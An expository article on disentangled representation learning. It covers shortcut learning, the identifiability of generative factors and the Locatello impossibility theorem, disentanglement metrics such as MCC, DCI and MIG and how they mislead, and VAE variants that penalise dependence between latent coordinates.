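# Disentangled representation learning as a route to intended solutions in neural networks

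## Shortcuts, intended solutions and the factors behind the data

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make a neural network describe data by the separate quantities that produced it. For a photograph, those might be the object, its position, its size and the background, each with its own number. An ordinary network mixes them across thousands of internal values. One reason for separating them is the hope that the network will then solve a task the way its designers intended, without relying on an accidental cue.

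The standard example of reliance on an accidental cue comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for cows on a beach. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, then detecting grass is a successful way to label cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this with many similar failures. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. The *intended solution* is the rule the designers wanted, here one that responds to the animal and so keeps working on the beach. Geirhos and colleagues concede that "intended" is in the eye of the beholder;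 the pixels don't indicate that the label should depend on the cow.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked models that take both images and text whether a given object was in a picture. Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026, recognised objects in everyday scenes 96.9% of the time when a typical companion object was present and 86.4% when it was missing. These figures are for the companion they found to make the most difference for each kind of object. They also tried naming the misleading cue in the prompt with three older models, and the gap remained. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports frequent reliance on such cues across 15 models and 124 patterns.

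### Why an ordinary test misses the shortcut

Researchers usually split the available data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts follow the same distribution, P. If every image P can produce contains either both a cow and grass or neither, a rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass have the same error rate under P. A larger test set from P cannot distinguish them. That requires images with only one of the two, which must be *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they come from a distribution other than P.

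Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcuts with a toy dataset of 4,000 training images, each showing a star or a moon on an otherwise empty canvas. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. At least three rules classify these images correctly: use shape, use location, or count white pixels, since the stars are larger. A fully connected network with three layers reached 100% accuracy on the training images. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to classify by location.

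In the toy case, the ordinary test only fails to detect the shortcut, but such a test can also mislead. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) recompressed the training images in the ImageNet photo collection so that each class tended to have a particular JPEG setting, one of 22, which left barely visible traces. It then strengthened the link between class and setting step by step. Once the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photos but rose on test photos compressed by the same scheme, so anyone testing only on the compressed photos would have seen the classifier improve.

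The choice between rules that score equally well can also depend on arbitrary details of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests that probed specific weaknesses, in fields including medical imaging and language processing. Training may therefore return a different rule even when one with the intended behaviour ties for the best score.

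### What tips a network towards one rule

In the toy example, the training labels do not favour shape over location or the reverse. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to the 2020 article, states that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either, but networks do have strong preferences. These come from *inductive bias*, the assumptions, built in on purpose or not, that make a learner favour some solutions over others. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method.

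Whether a network relies on location to tell the stars from the moons depends on its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, and the one that Geirhos and colleagues trained then averaged the results over all positions, so its output hardly depends on location. It scored 100% both on the training images and on images with the shapes in random places. However, that test varied only location, so the network may have been counting white pixels. Designers can also use this method only against cues they have already thought of.

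Without such a block, the usual architectures tend to favour the same cue. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. All three favoured colour. The paper's explanation is that colour is simpler to learn. A network with about 1,200 parameters could learn the colour labels, while shape needed about 17,600. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) also attributes the bias towards simple functions to common architectural choices.

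Training data can work against a shortcut or for it. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that sheer quantity helps, since large datasets contain shortcuts too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact account, in which the network behaves like a program that compresses the training labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for each example because its predictions are imperfect, so on N examples the total is L + N·D. The shortcut is cheap to write down (small L) and the robust rule predicts better (small D). The robust rule wins once

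N > (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

If cows always appear on grass, the two rules predict equally well, the denominator is zero, and no amount of data is enough. Too much data can also be a problem, because when N is very large, a third rule becomes worth its added complexity. This rule uses background details to infer which environment an image comes from and adjusts its answer to match, and it can fail in a new environment. Networks trained on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks moved between solutions in the order the theory predicts.

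Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero as soon as the network gives the right labels with confidence, whichever cue it uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that this encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Disentanglement methods mostly change the loss, so that minimizing it requires more than correct labels.

The evidence on optimisers is mixed, so changing the optimiser is not a dependable way to avoid shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two standard optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner that gives away the class. When the patch colours were swapped at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a single pixel that gives away the class. SGD did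 better than Adam and the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint, but its performance fell more than theirs as the pixel grew brighter.

### Factors, encoders and readouts

All four sources affect which cue a network picks, whereas disentanglement starts from how the data arise. Three numbers determine an image of one coloured square on a black background: the horizontal position p, the size s and the colour c. These are the image's *factors of variation*, also called generative factors. The *generator* g is the function that turns factors into pixels, so with z = (p, s, c) the image is x = g(z). The drawings that Scimeca and colleagues used come from a generator of this kind, whose factors (shape, size, orientation, two position coordinates and colour) yield nearly three million images. For photographs, nobody has the function g or a full list of factors, so x = g(z) is a modelling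 assumption.

An *encoder* is a learned function that maps an image to a *representation*, a list of numbers called latent coordinates. A *readout* is a small predictor that takes a fixed representation as input, such as a weighted sum of the coordinates used to predict whether the square in the image is large.

A representation is *disentangled* when each latent coordinate follows one factor and each factor can be read off simply. For the square, (−s, 2c, p) qualifies, since reordering, flipping or stretching the coordinates does no harm. In an *entangled* representation the coordinates each mix several factors, as in

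h₁ = p + s,  h₂ = p − s,  h₃ = c + p·s.

A weighted sum of h₁, h₂ and h₃ can compute size, which is (h₁ − h₂)/2, but not colour, which is h₃ − (h₁² − h₂²)/4. So a simple readout would recover colour poorly even though the encoder has kept all the information about it.

This is a working definition. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that the field has no widely accepted definition, though the usual intuition is that each coordinate corresponds to one factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) puts the condition on the decoder, the network that turns a representation back into an image. Changing one part of the representation must alter the image exactly as changing the corresponding true factors would.

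Geirhos and colleagues give disentanglement one short paragraph, in a list of research directions that also includes data augmentation and meta-learning. They note that a classifier may use any feature that separates the classes and ignore the rest, whereas a network that learns to generate the data has to model every variation in them. A generative model of cow photographs, for example, has to model the cow. They add that this does not by itself give representations useful for later tasks, let alone for out-of-distribution data. The entangled code for the square shows one reason. It determines the image just as fully as the disentangled code, so training a network to reproduce the image does not favour either. They describe disentanglement research as an attempt to make up for this by giving the representation a good structure, with the aim of recovering the true generating factors from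 observations. The article reports no experiment on whether that works, and an impossibility theorem rules out recovering the factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

### Recovery, selection and transfer

Getting from disentanglement to intended solutions takes three steps, and each can fail separately. *Recovery* means the representation separates the factors. *Selection* means the predictor uses the factor the task is about. *Transfer* means both the encoder and the predictor still work under new conditions.

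A readout trained on a perfectly disentangled representation can still rely on a shortcut. Suppose an encoder recovers two factors perfectly: a is +1 for a cow and −1 for no cow, and b is +k for grass and −k for no grass, where k is the scale the encoder has learned. Every training photograph contains both a cow and grass or neither. A readout with the score w₁a + w₂b, where a positive score means "cow", is trained from zero weights by gradient descent on cross-entropy. Every training example pushes (w₁, w₂) in the direction (1, k), so the weights keep that proportion. A cow on a beach has a = 1 and b = −k, so its score is proportional to 1 − k². With k = 2 the score is negative, and the readout answers "no cow" because there is no grass.

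Trained networks can represent the intended features well and still rely on spurious ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a bird classifier with 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background reached 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds, so it had already learned to represent the birds well. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied small networks trained on strings of bits, where a simple spurious pattern usually agreed with the harder pattern that defined the label. The neurons split into two groups, one for each pattern, and the two were disentangled in the last layer without special training. The spurious group kept its weight in the output even after the network had learned the harder pattern, especially when the two patterns agreed most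 of the time. The networks eventually fit the correct rule when given unlimited fresh data, but the delay hurt performance when data was limited.

Selecting the intended solution therefore requires information beyond the recovered factors, such as labelled images of cows away from grass. Disentanglement might reduce how much of this information is needed, because the model in the cow example can be corrected by changing one weight. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

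Transfer can fail even after the other two steps succeed. An encoder that separates cow from grass on pastures has never processed sand or sea glare, so its cow coordinate may be wrong on a beach. Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on images from wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. On full images, it mislabelled 19.06% of animals at sites it had seen in training and 41.04% at new ones. They then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background and comes close to doing the selection by hand. Errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

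## What recovering the factors means, and why unlabelled data cannot guarantee it

An encoder trained on unlabelled images cannot compare its coordinates with the true factors during training. Whether it can be relied on to find them depends on how many different sets of factors would explain the images equally well. An explanation consists of a probability distribution over the factors and a generator g. The factors are *identifiable* when every explanation that meets the stated assumptions and produces the observed distribution of images has the same factors, up to harmless differences.

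Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe these differences using the combined effect of the generator and encoder. If e is the encoder, then e(g(z)) = h(z) for some function h, and recovery depends on what h does to the factors. In the best case, h only reorders them and multiplies each by a non-zero number, as in the code (−s, 2c, p) for the coloured square. No method can determine the order, direction or unit of the coordinates, because nothing in a picture fixes them.

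A weaker result allows h to stretch each coordinate by its own invertible function, so z₁ might come back as z₁³, but each coordinate still depends on only one factor. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that whether the stretching does harm depends on the use. A statistician can use a stretched variable to correct for its influence on two other quantities, but not to measure the size of an effect on the variable itself.

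An even weaker definition allows h to be any invertible linear mix of the factors. A linear readout can undo such a mix, but the representation is still entangled. This kind of ambiguity causes the problem described below.

### Two Gaussian factors and a rotation

Suppose that pictures of a white square vary in two ways, horizontal position z₁ and size z₂. Both are measured from their averages, in units that give each a standard normal distribution, and they are independent. Their joint density is

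p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and a rotation does not change areas, u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same joint density. They are also two independent standard normal variables. To get the same pictures from them, define a new generator that first undoes the rotation:

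g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2).

The two expressions in the brackets are z₁ and z₂. For example, a square one unit to the right of average and one unit larger than average has z = (1, 1) and u = (0, 1.41). So g′(0, 1.41) is the same picture as g(1, 1).

There are now two explanations of the data. In one, the factors are position and size. In the other, they are u₁ and u₂, where raising u₁ moves the square right and shrinks it, and raising u₂ moves it right and enlarges it. In both, the factors are independent standard normal variables, and each picture is as likely under one explanation as under the other. More pictures would therefore not favour either, and the same argument works for any other angle.

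In this case, the second explanation is no more complicated than the first, so a preference for simpler solutions would not rule it out. The first layer of a typical decoder multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and that matrix can absorb the rotation. This changes neither the number of weights nor the sum of their squares, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't favor either explanation.

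### Why linear mixing is easier

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the older statistical study of how to recover independent sources from their mixtures. In its linear form, the generator is a matrix A, so x = Az. An algorithm can first remove all correlations from the data and give every direction the same variance. After that, only a rotation or reflection remains unknown, the same ambiguity as in the Gaussian example.

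With other distributions, the rotation can be detected. If z₁ and z₂ are each uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them variance 1, the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation they fill a diamond whose corners lie 2.45 from the centre. When u₂ is near 2.45, u₁ has to be near 0, but when u₂ is 0, u₁ can be anything between −2.45 and 2.45. The rotated coordinates are therefore uncorrelated but no longer independent. An algorithm can recover the original factors, up to order, sign and scale, by rotating the data until the coordinates are independent.

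This works if at most one factor is Gaussian, a condition that Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) restate in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. Two Gaussian factors together form a round cloud, so no test of independence can find its original orientation. This ambiguity doesn't arise when only one factor is Gaussian.

But cameras are not linear. Moving a square to the right switches some pixels off and others on, which no weighted sum of position and size can reproduce. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence no longer determines the factors once the generator may be nonlinear. Linear ICA works because it considers only linear alternatives. A nonlinear alternative can transform the factors into Gaussian ones, rotate them, which does not change their distribution, and then reverse the first transformation.

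Suppose two independent factors are each uniform between 0 and 1, and one example has the values (0.9, 0.5). The standard normal values with the same percentiles are 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting these back into percentiles gives (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first factor, from 0.9 to 0.6, changes both new coordinates, to (0.57, 0.57). Yet over the whole population the new coordinates are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the diamond that revealed the rotation in the linear case does not appear.

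### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a general theorem about disentanglement. Let z consist of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, with two properties:

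- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any one factor changes. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

The proof builds these functions explicitly. Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of factor i, which gives the share of cases at or below a given value, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

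1. Replace each factor zᵢ by Fᵢ(zᵢ). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply by a matrix A that preserves lengths and has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard normal variables, but each one now mixes all the factors.
4. Apply Φ to each, and then Fᵢ⁻¹. This restores the original distribution of every factor.

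Together, the steps give f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A·Φ⁻¹(F(z)))). Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately, so only step 3 mixes them. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by nonzero slopes, so it is nonzero whenever Aᵢⱼ is.

The proof uses the matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1. The first entry of v is √α, for any α between 0 and 0.5, and the other entries are equal to each other. With two factors and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). A is a reflection, which works as well as a rotation because it also preserves lengths. Each α gives a different A, so there are infinitely many functions f.

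Suppose some method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of z. The same images could have come from a generator whose factors are f(z), and relative to those factors the representation is completely entangled. The method uses only the images, which have the same distribution in both cases, so it would return the same representation in both and must fail in at least one.

This means no algorithm that uses only unlabelled, independently drawn images can guarantee recovering the factors for arbitrary generators, regardless of the number of images or the size of the network. The theorem applies only to independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Dependence alone seems unlikely to restore the guarantee, because a method could use it only if its form were known.

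Locatello and colleagues say that recovering the factors remains possible under further assumptions about both the learning method and the data. The method needs an inductive bias, and the data must be such that the solutions this bias favours are the true ones. Otherwise, the bias only makes the method return the same wrong answer more consistently. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing biases work in practice.

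The construction also suggests what kind of data could help. The function f has to preserve only the distribution of single images. If images come in pairs from neighbouring video frames, a rival explanation must also reproduce the distribution of pairs, and most choices of f do not. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues on sparse transitions relies on this.

### Test images with known factors

Researchers measure recovery on image sets generated from known factors. The most common is dSprites, which shows a heart, an ellipse or a square on a plain background. Its factors are shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Shapes3D contains computer-rendered scenes of a three-dimensional object in a room. Cars3D shows car models from different angles, in 183 categories by Klindt and colleagues' count. MPI3D is the closest to ordinary photography, because it includes real images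 of a robotic arm.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) also includes three harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. In these versions, the known factors no longer determine the whole image. The paper's models lost the shape information on the *Scream* version and ignored the noise on the noisy one.

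These sets are more convenient than natural data. In the standard versions, each image is drawn independently, each factor takes a value from a fixed list, and the factors vary independently of one another, so a heart is no more likely than a square to be on the left. The theorem assumes factors with a density, which factors limited to a list of values do not have. The problem remains, because if every combination of values is equally common, any reshuffling of the combinations gives another explanation of the same images.

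### Scoring the match

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how well individual coordinates follow individual factors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Encode a set of test images whose factors are known.
2. Compute the correlation between every factor and every latent coordinate, and drop the minus signs.
3. Pair each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairing with the largest total correlation.
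4. Average the correlations of the chosen pairs.

For d factors and d coordinates ẑ, Yao and colleagues write this as

MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

Many papers multiply the result by 100. Flips don't affect the result because the signs are dropped, order doesn't affect it because of the pairing, and scale doesn't affect it because correlation doesn't depend on scale. With rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, the result is also unaffected by any stretching that keeps or reverses that order.

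The pairing has to be chosen for all factors together. Suppose the first factor has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two coordinates, and the second factor has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Taking the largest correlation first leaves the second factor with 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The best pairing matches the first factor with the second coordinate and the second factor with the first, for an average of 0.8.

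After the 45-degree rotation, the correlation between z₁ and u₁ is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the other three pairs have the same value apart from sign. The MCC is therefore 71, although both coordinates mix the two factors equally. With rank correlation it is about 69. So for two factors, a score near 70 is compatible with no separation. Equal mixing gives a lower score when there are more factors. If a rotation or reflection mixes four independent factors equally, the correlations are 1/√4 apart from sign, and the MCC is 50. An MCC of 70 is therefore stronger evidence of separation when a test has many factors than when it has two.

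*DCI disentanglement* starts from prediction instead of correlation. The abbreviation stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that come from the same procedure. For each factor, a researcher trains a predictor on all latent coordinates, often an ensemble of decision trees, and records how much each coordinate contributed. For coordinate i, dividing these contributions by their sum gives shares pᵢⱼ, one for each factor j. The coordinate's score is

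Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. A coordinate that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all factors scores 0. With two factors, shares of 90% and 10% give 0.53, so the score falls quickly with slight mixing. The overall figure is an average that gives more weight to coordinates that contribute more. Completeness applies the same calculation to factors, and is low when a factor is spread over several coordinates. Informativeness measures how well the predictors do.

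The *mutual information gap* (MIG) compares the two coordinates that have the most mutual information with each factor. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score for each factor is the difference between these two mutual information values, divided by the factor's entropy, and the MIG is the average score over all factors. To estimate it, Locatello and colleagues sorted each coordinate's values across 10,000 encoded images into 20 bins.

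Another measure, R², is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain. If the predictor is a weighted sum of all coordinates, R² indicates whether the factors are present up to a linear mix. The table gives the ideal values of the four scores for two independent Gaussian factors, ignoring estimation error.

| Latent coordinates | MCC | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
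| −z₂, 3z₁ (reordered, flipped, rescaled) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u₁, u₂ (rotated by 45 degrees) | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₁, z₁, z₂ (one factor stored twice) | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Duplicating a coordinate halves the MIG even though it mixes no factors, while rotating the representation leaves R² unchanged. The scores measure different properties, so a comparison of methods can change with the choice of score. Locatello and colleagues found that most scores ranked trained models similarly on dSprites but agreed only mildly on several other image sets. The scores they compared also include the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, Modularity and SAP.

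The same name can also refer to different calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines MCC as the best R² that a small network reaches when predicting each factor from any single coordinate, and the same coordinate can be used for more than one factor. For the 45-degree rotation, this version gives 50 instead of the usual 71, because R² here is the square of the correlation.

### Categories and symmetries

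Correlation requires numbers in a meaningful order, and shapes have no such order. Suppose that a test set labels its three shapes 1, 2 and 3 and contains each equally often, and that an encoder separates them perfectly at evenly spaced values. If the encoder places them in the order 1, 3, 2, the correlation is 0.5. Of the six possible orders, four give 0.5 and two give 1. On a test with five factors, an order that gives 0.5 lowers an otherwise perfect encoder's MCC by 10 points.

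Klindt and colleagues observed this on dSprites. Their model, SlowVAE, had a low correlation for shape, while a rival, permutation-contrastive learning, had a high one. Plots of the coordinates showed that SlowVAE separated the three shapes more clearly, but in a different order from the labels. One remedy is to try every order of the labels and keep the best, which is feasible for three shapes but not for the 183 categories of Cars3D. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) avoids the problem by turning each category into a separate yes-or-no concept before computing the MCC.

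Rotation causes a different error. The dSprites labels run through a full circle for every shape, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Identical images therefore have different labels, so no encoder can match them all. Klindt and colleagues found that several models represented the angle as a wave, with one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square. This is a sensible way to encode the symmetries, but it can correlate poorly with the labelled angle. Over the full range of labels, a sine wave with one cycle has a correlation of 0.78 with the angle, one with two cycles has 0.39, and one with four has 0.19. Shifting each wave by a quarter-cycle, which makes it a cosine, lowers all three correlations to zero.

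Even for a shape without symmetry, a sine or cosine alone does not determine the angle, because most values occur twice per cycle, but the two together do. MCC pairs each factor with a single coordinate, so it can count only one of them. When Joshi and colleagues stored each factor as a sine and a cosine, the MCC was about 0.85 even though the factors were fully recoverable, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. A low MCC on dSprites may therefore partly reflect the labels, and the correlations for position and scale are easier to trust than those for shape and rotation.

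### When a high score misleads

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on artificial representations whose quality they knew in advance. No training was involved, so any error came from the score. They also reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on ICA and on the related problem of recovering causal variables. MCC was the most common measure, used in 25 papers, compared with nine for R² and two for DCI. None used MIG, but *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports it alongside DCI and the FactorVAE score. MCC also remains in use, for example in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), which includes SlowVAE among its comparison methods.

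Some of the failures occur when a representation has fewer or more coordinates than there are factors. The MCC was still perfect when a representation kept only one of ten independent factors, because it averaged over matched pairs only. Extra coordinates can raise the DCI disentanglement score without reducing mixing. For linear mixtures, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the coordinates were just as entangled.

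A small test set can produce a high MCC from noise, because the pairing step picks the largest of many accidental correlations. With m random coordinates and n test images, the expected score is at least roughly √(2·log m / n). In the simulations it was higher, reaching 0.83 with only two images per coordinate. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC with fewer than ten images per coordinate. This is a problem for anyone who analyses thousands of a language model's internal values using a few hundred examples. The standard image sets are large enough to largely avoid it, since the formula gives 0.02 for 10 coordinates and 10,000 images.

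Correlated factors are the more serious problem because shortcuts arise from them. Suppose an encoder's coordinates are z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, so each contains half as much of the wrong factor as of the right one. The formula of Joshi and colleagues gives these coordinates an MCC of 89 if the factors are independent and 99 if the factors have a correlation of 0.9. The encoder is no better in the second case, but the factors are so closely correlated that mixing them hardly lowers each coordinate's correlation with the right one. In photographs where cows nearly always stand on grass, a coordinate that mixes cow and grass would score almost as well as one that follows the cow alone.

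DCI disentanglement errs in the opposite direction on correlated factors, giving even moderately mixed coordinates scores close to zero. A linear mixture that preserves all the information therefore looks like a representation that recovered nothing. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² from all coordinates together measures only whether the information is preserved, so it cannot distinguish separated factors from a linear mixture, as the table shows.

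R² from a single coordinate does not reliably show whether that coordinate has isolated one factor, either. Yao and colleagues simulated three causally related factors and trained an encoder to extract only the first. The coordinate explained 99.8% of the variance of that factor, but also 75% and 80% of the variance of the other two, because they were related to it. They then deliberately mixed the other two factors into the coordinate. Its R² for those factors fell to 54% and 66%, so the mixed coordinate looked more selective than the original.

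Their alternative, T-MEX, tests statistically whether each coordinate still depends on each factor when all other factors are held fixed. A coordinate that contains only "cow" passes, because among pictures with the same animal it does not vary with the grass. The score counts the mismatches between the dependencies found and those intended. It averaged 0.12 for the good coordinate and 2.00 for the spoiled one, one mismatch for each unwanted factor. This comes closer to what disentanglement means, but the test needs enough variation in the data. If cow and grass always occur together, there are no pictures in which one changes while the other stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues also found that T-MEX does not properly handle dropped factors and surplus coordinates.

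Another option is to change the test data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* selects the best coordinate for each concept on one dataset, then measures their correlation on a second dataset in which the concepts vary independently. The association between cow and grass can then no longer raise the score of a coordinate that mixes them. However, if the encoder was trained on data in which the two were associated, the second dataset is also out-of-distribution for the encoder. A low score could then mean that the encoder never separated the factors, or that it separated them only on data like its training data.

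## Variational autoencoders that penalise dependence between latent coordinates

Most methods proposed in the late 2010s for disentangling the factors in unlabelled images are variants of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. These variants push the latent coordinates towards statistical independence. The impossibility theorem shows that independence alone cannot identify the true factors, because entangled coordinates can be just as independent. Yet some of these models separated the factors of standard test sets fairly well, and much of the later work is about why.

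### How a VAE works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A VAE does the same with noise added in the middle. For each training image x:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent coordinate j. These define a normal distribution q(z|x), in which the coordinates do not correlate with one another.
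2. The VAE draws a random sample from it, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise.
3. The decoder turns the sample z back into an image.
4. A reconstruction term compares this image with x, typically by squared error or cross-entropy.
5. A second term measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed *prior* p(z), normally a set of independent standard normal variables. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

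Training maximises the average over all images of

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation E is over the random samples. This quantity is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. With normal distributions, the KL term has a simple formula:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

Suppose a coordinate encodes the horizontal position of a square, and for one image it has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Its KL penalty is 2.3. Making it ten times more precise (σ = 0.01) raises the penalty to 4.6. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but it is pure noise. Trained VAEs usually end up with some precise coordinates and some that are almost all noise, which the decoder ignores. After training, researchers normally use the means as the representation and drop the noise.

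### Penalties on dependence

Higgins and colleagues proposed *β-VAE* in 2017. It multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1, so with β = 4 the penalty on the coordinate above rises from 2.3 to 9.2. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe this as a limit on how much information the code can carry, and note that reconstructions get worse.

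Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace the problem to two quantities inside the KL term. Let q(z) be the distribution of sampled codes over the whole dataset. Then the average KL term equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, so penalising it more heavily removes information that the decoder needs. The other part pushes the codes as a whole towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divide this part again:

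KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The sum on the right depends only on each coordinate's own distribution. The term before it is the *total correlation*, which compares the joint distribution of the coordinates with what it would be if they were independent. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* gives a formula for the total correlation of normal variables, which for two coordinates with correlation ρ reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14, and 0.9 gives 0.83.

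*FactorVAE*, from Kim and Mnih, and *β-TCVAE*, from Chen and colleagues, both keep the ordinary VAE objective and subtract an extra multiple of the total correlation. Both estimate this quantity, because calculating it exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset for every code. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch, which removes any dependence between coordinates. A discriminator network then learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If D(z) is its estimated probability that z is real, the average of log(D(z)/(1 − D(z))) over real codes approximates the total correlation. β-TCVAE instead estimates q(z) from the codes in the current batch with a weighted formula, which requires no second network but gives a biased estimate.

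*DIP-VAE*, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, uses the covariance matrix C of the coordinates. It subtracts

λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²,

which is zero when the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In DIP-VAE-I, C is the covariance of the means, and in DIP-VAE-II it is the covariance of the noisy samples. Covariance is easy to compute, but it misses dependence of other kinds, such as that between the rotated coordinates of two uniform factors.

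Kim and Mnih found that FactorVAE disentangled better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues reported a similar advantage for β-TCVAE, and attributed the success of β-VAE to the total correlation inside its KL term. But Kim and Mnih also warn that a low total correlation isn't enough, because a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. The two rotated Gaussian coordinates from the previous section, u₁ and u₂, also have a total correlation of zero, and they keep all the information but still mix position with size.

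### The 12,000-model experiment

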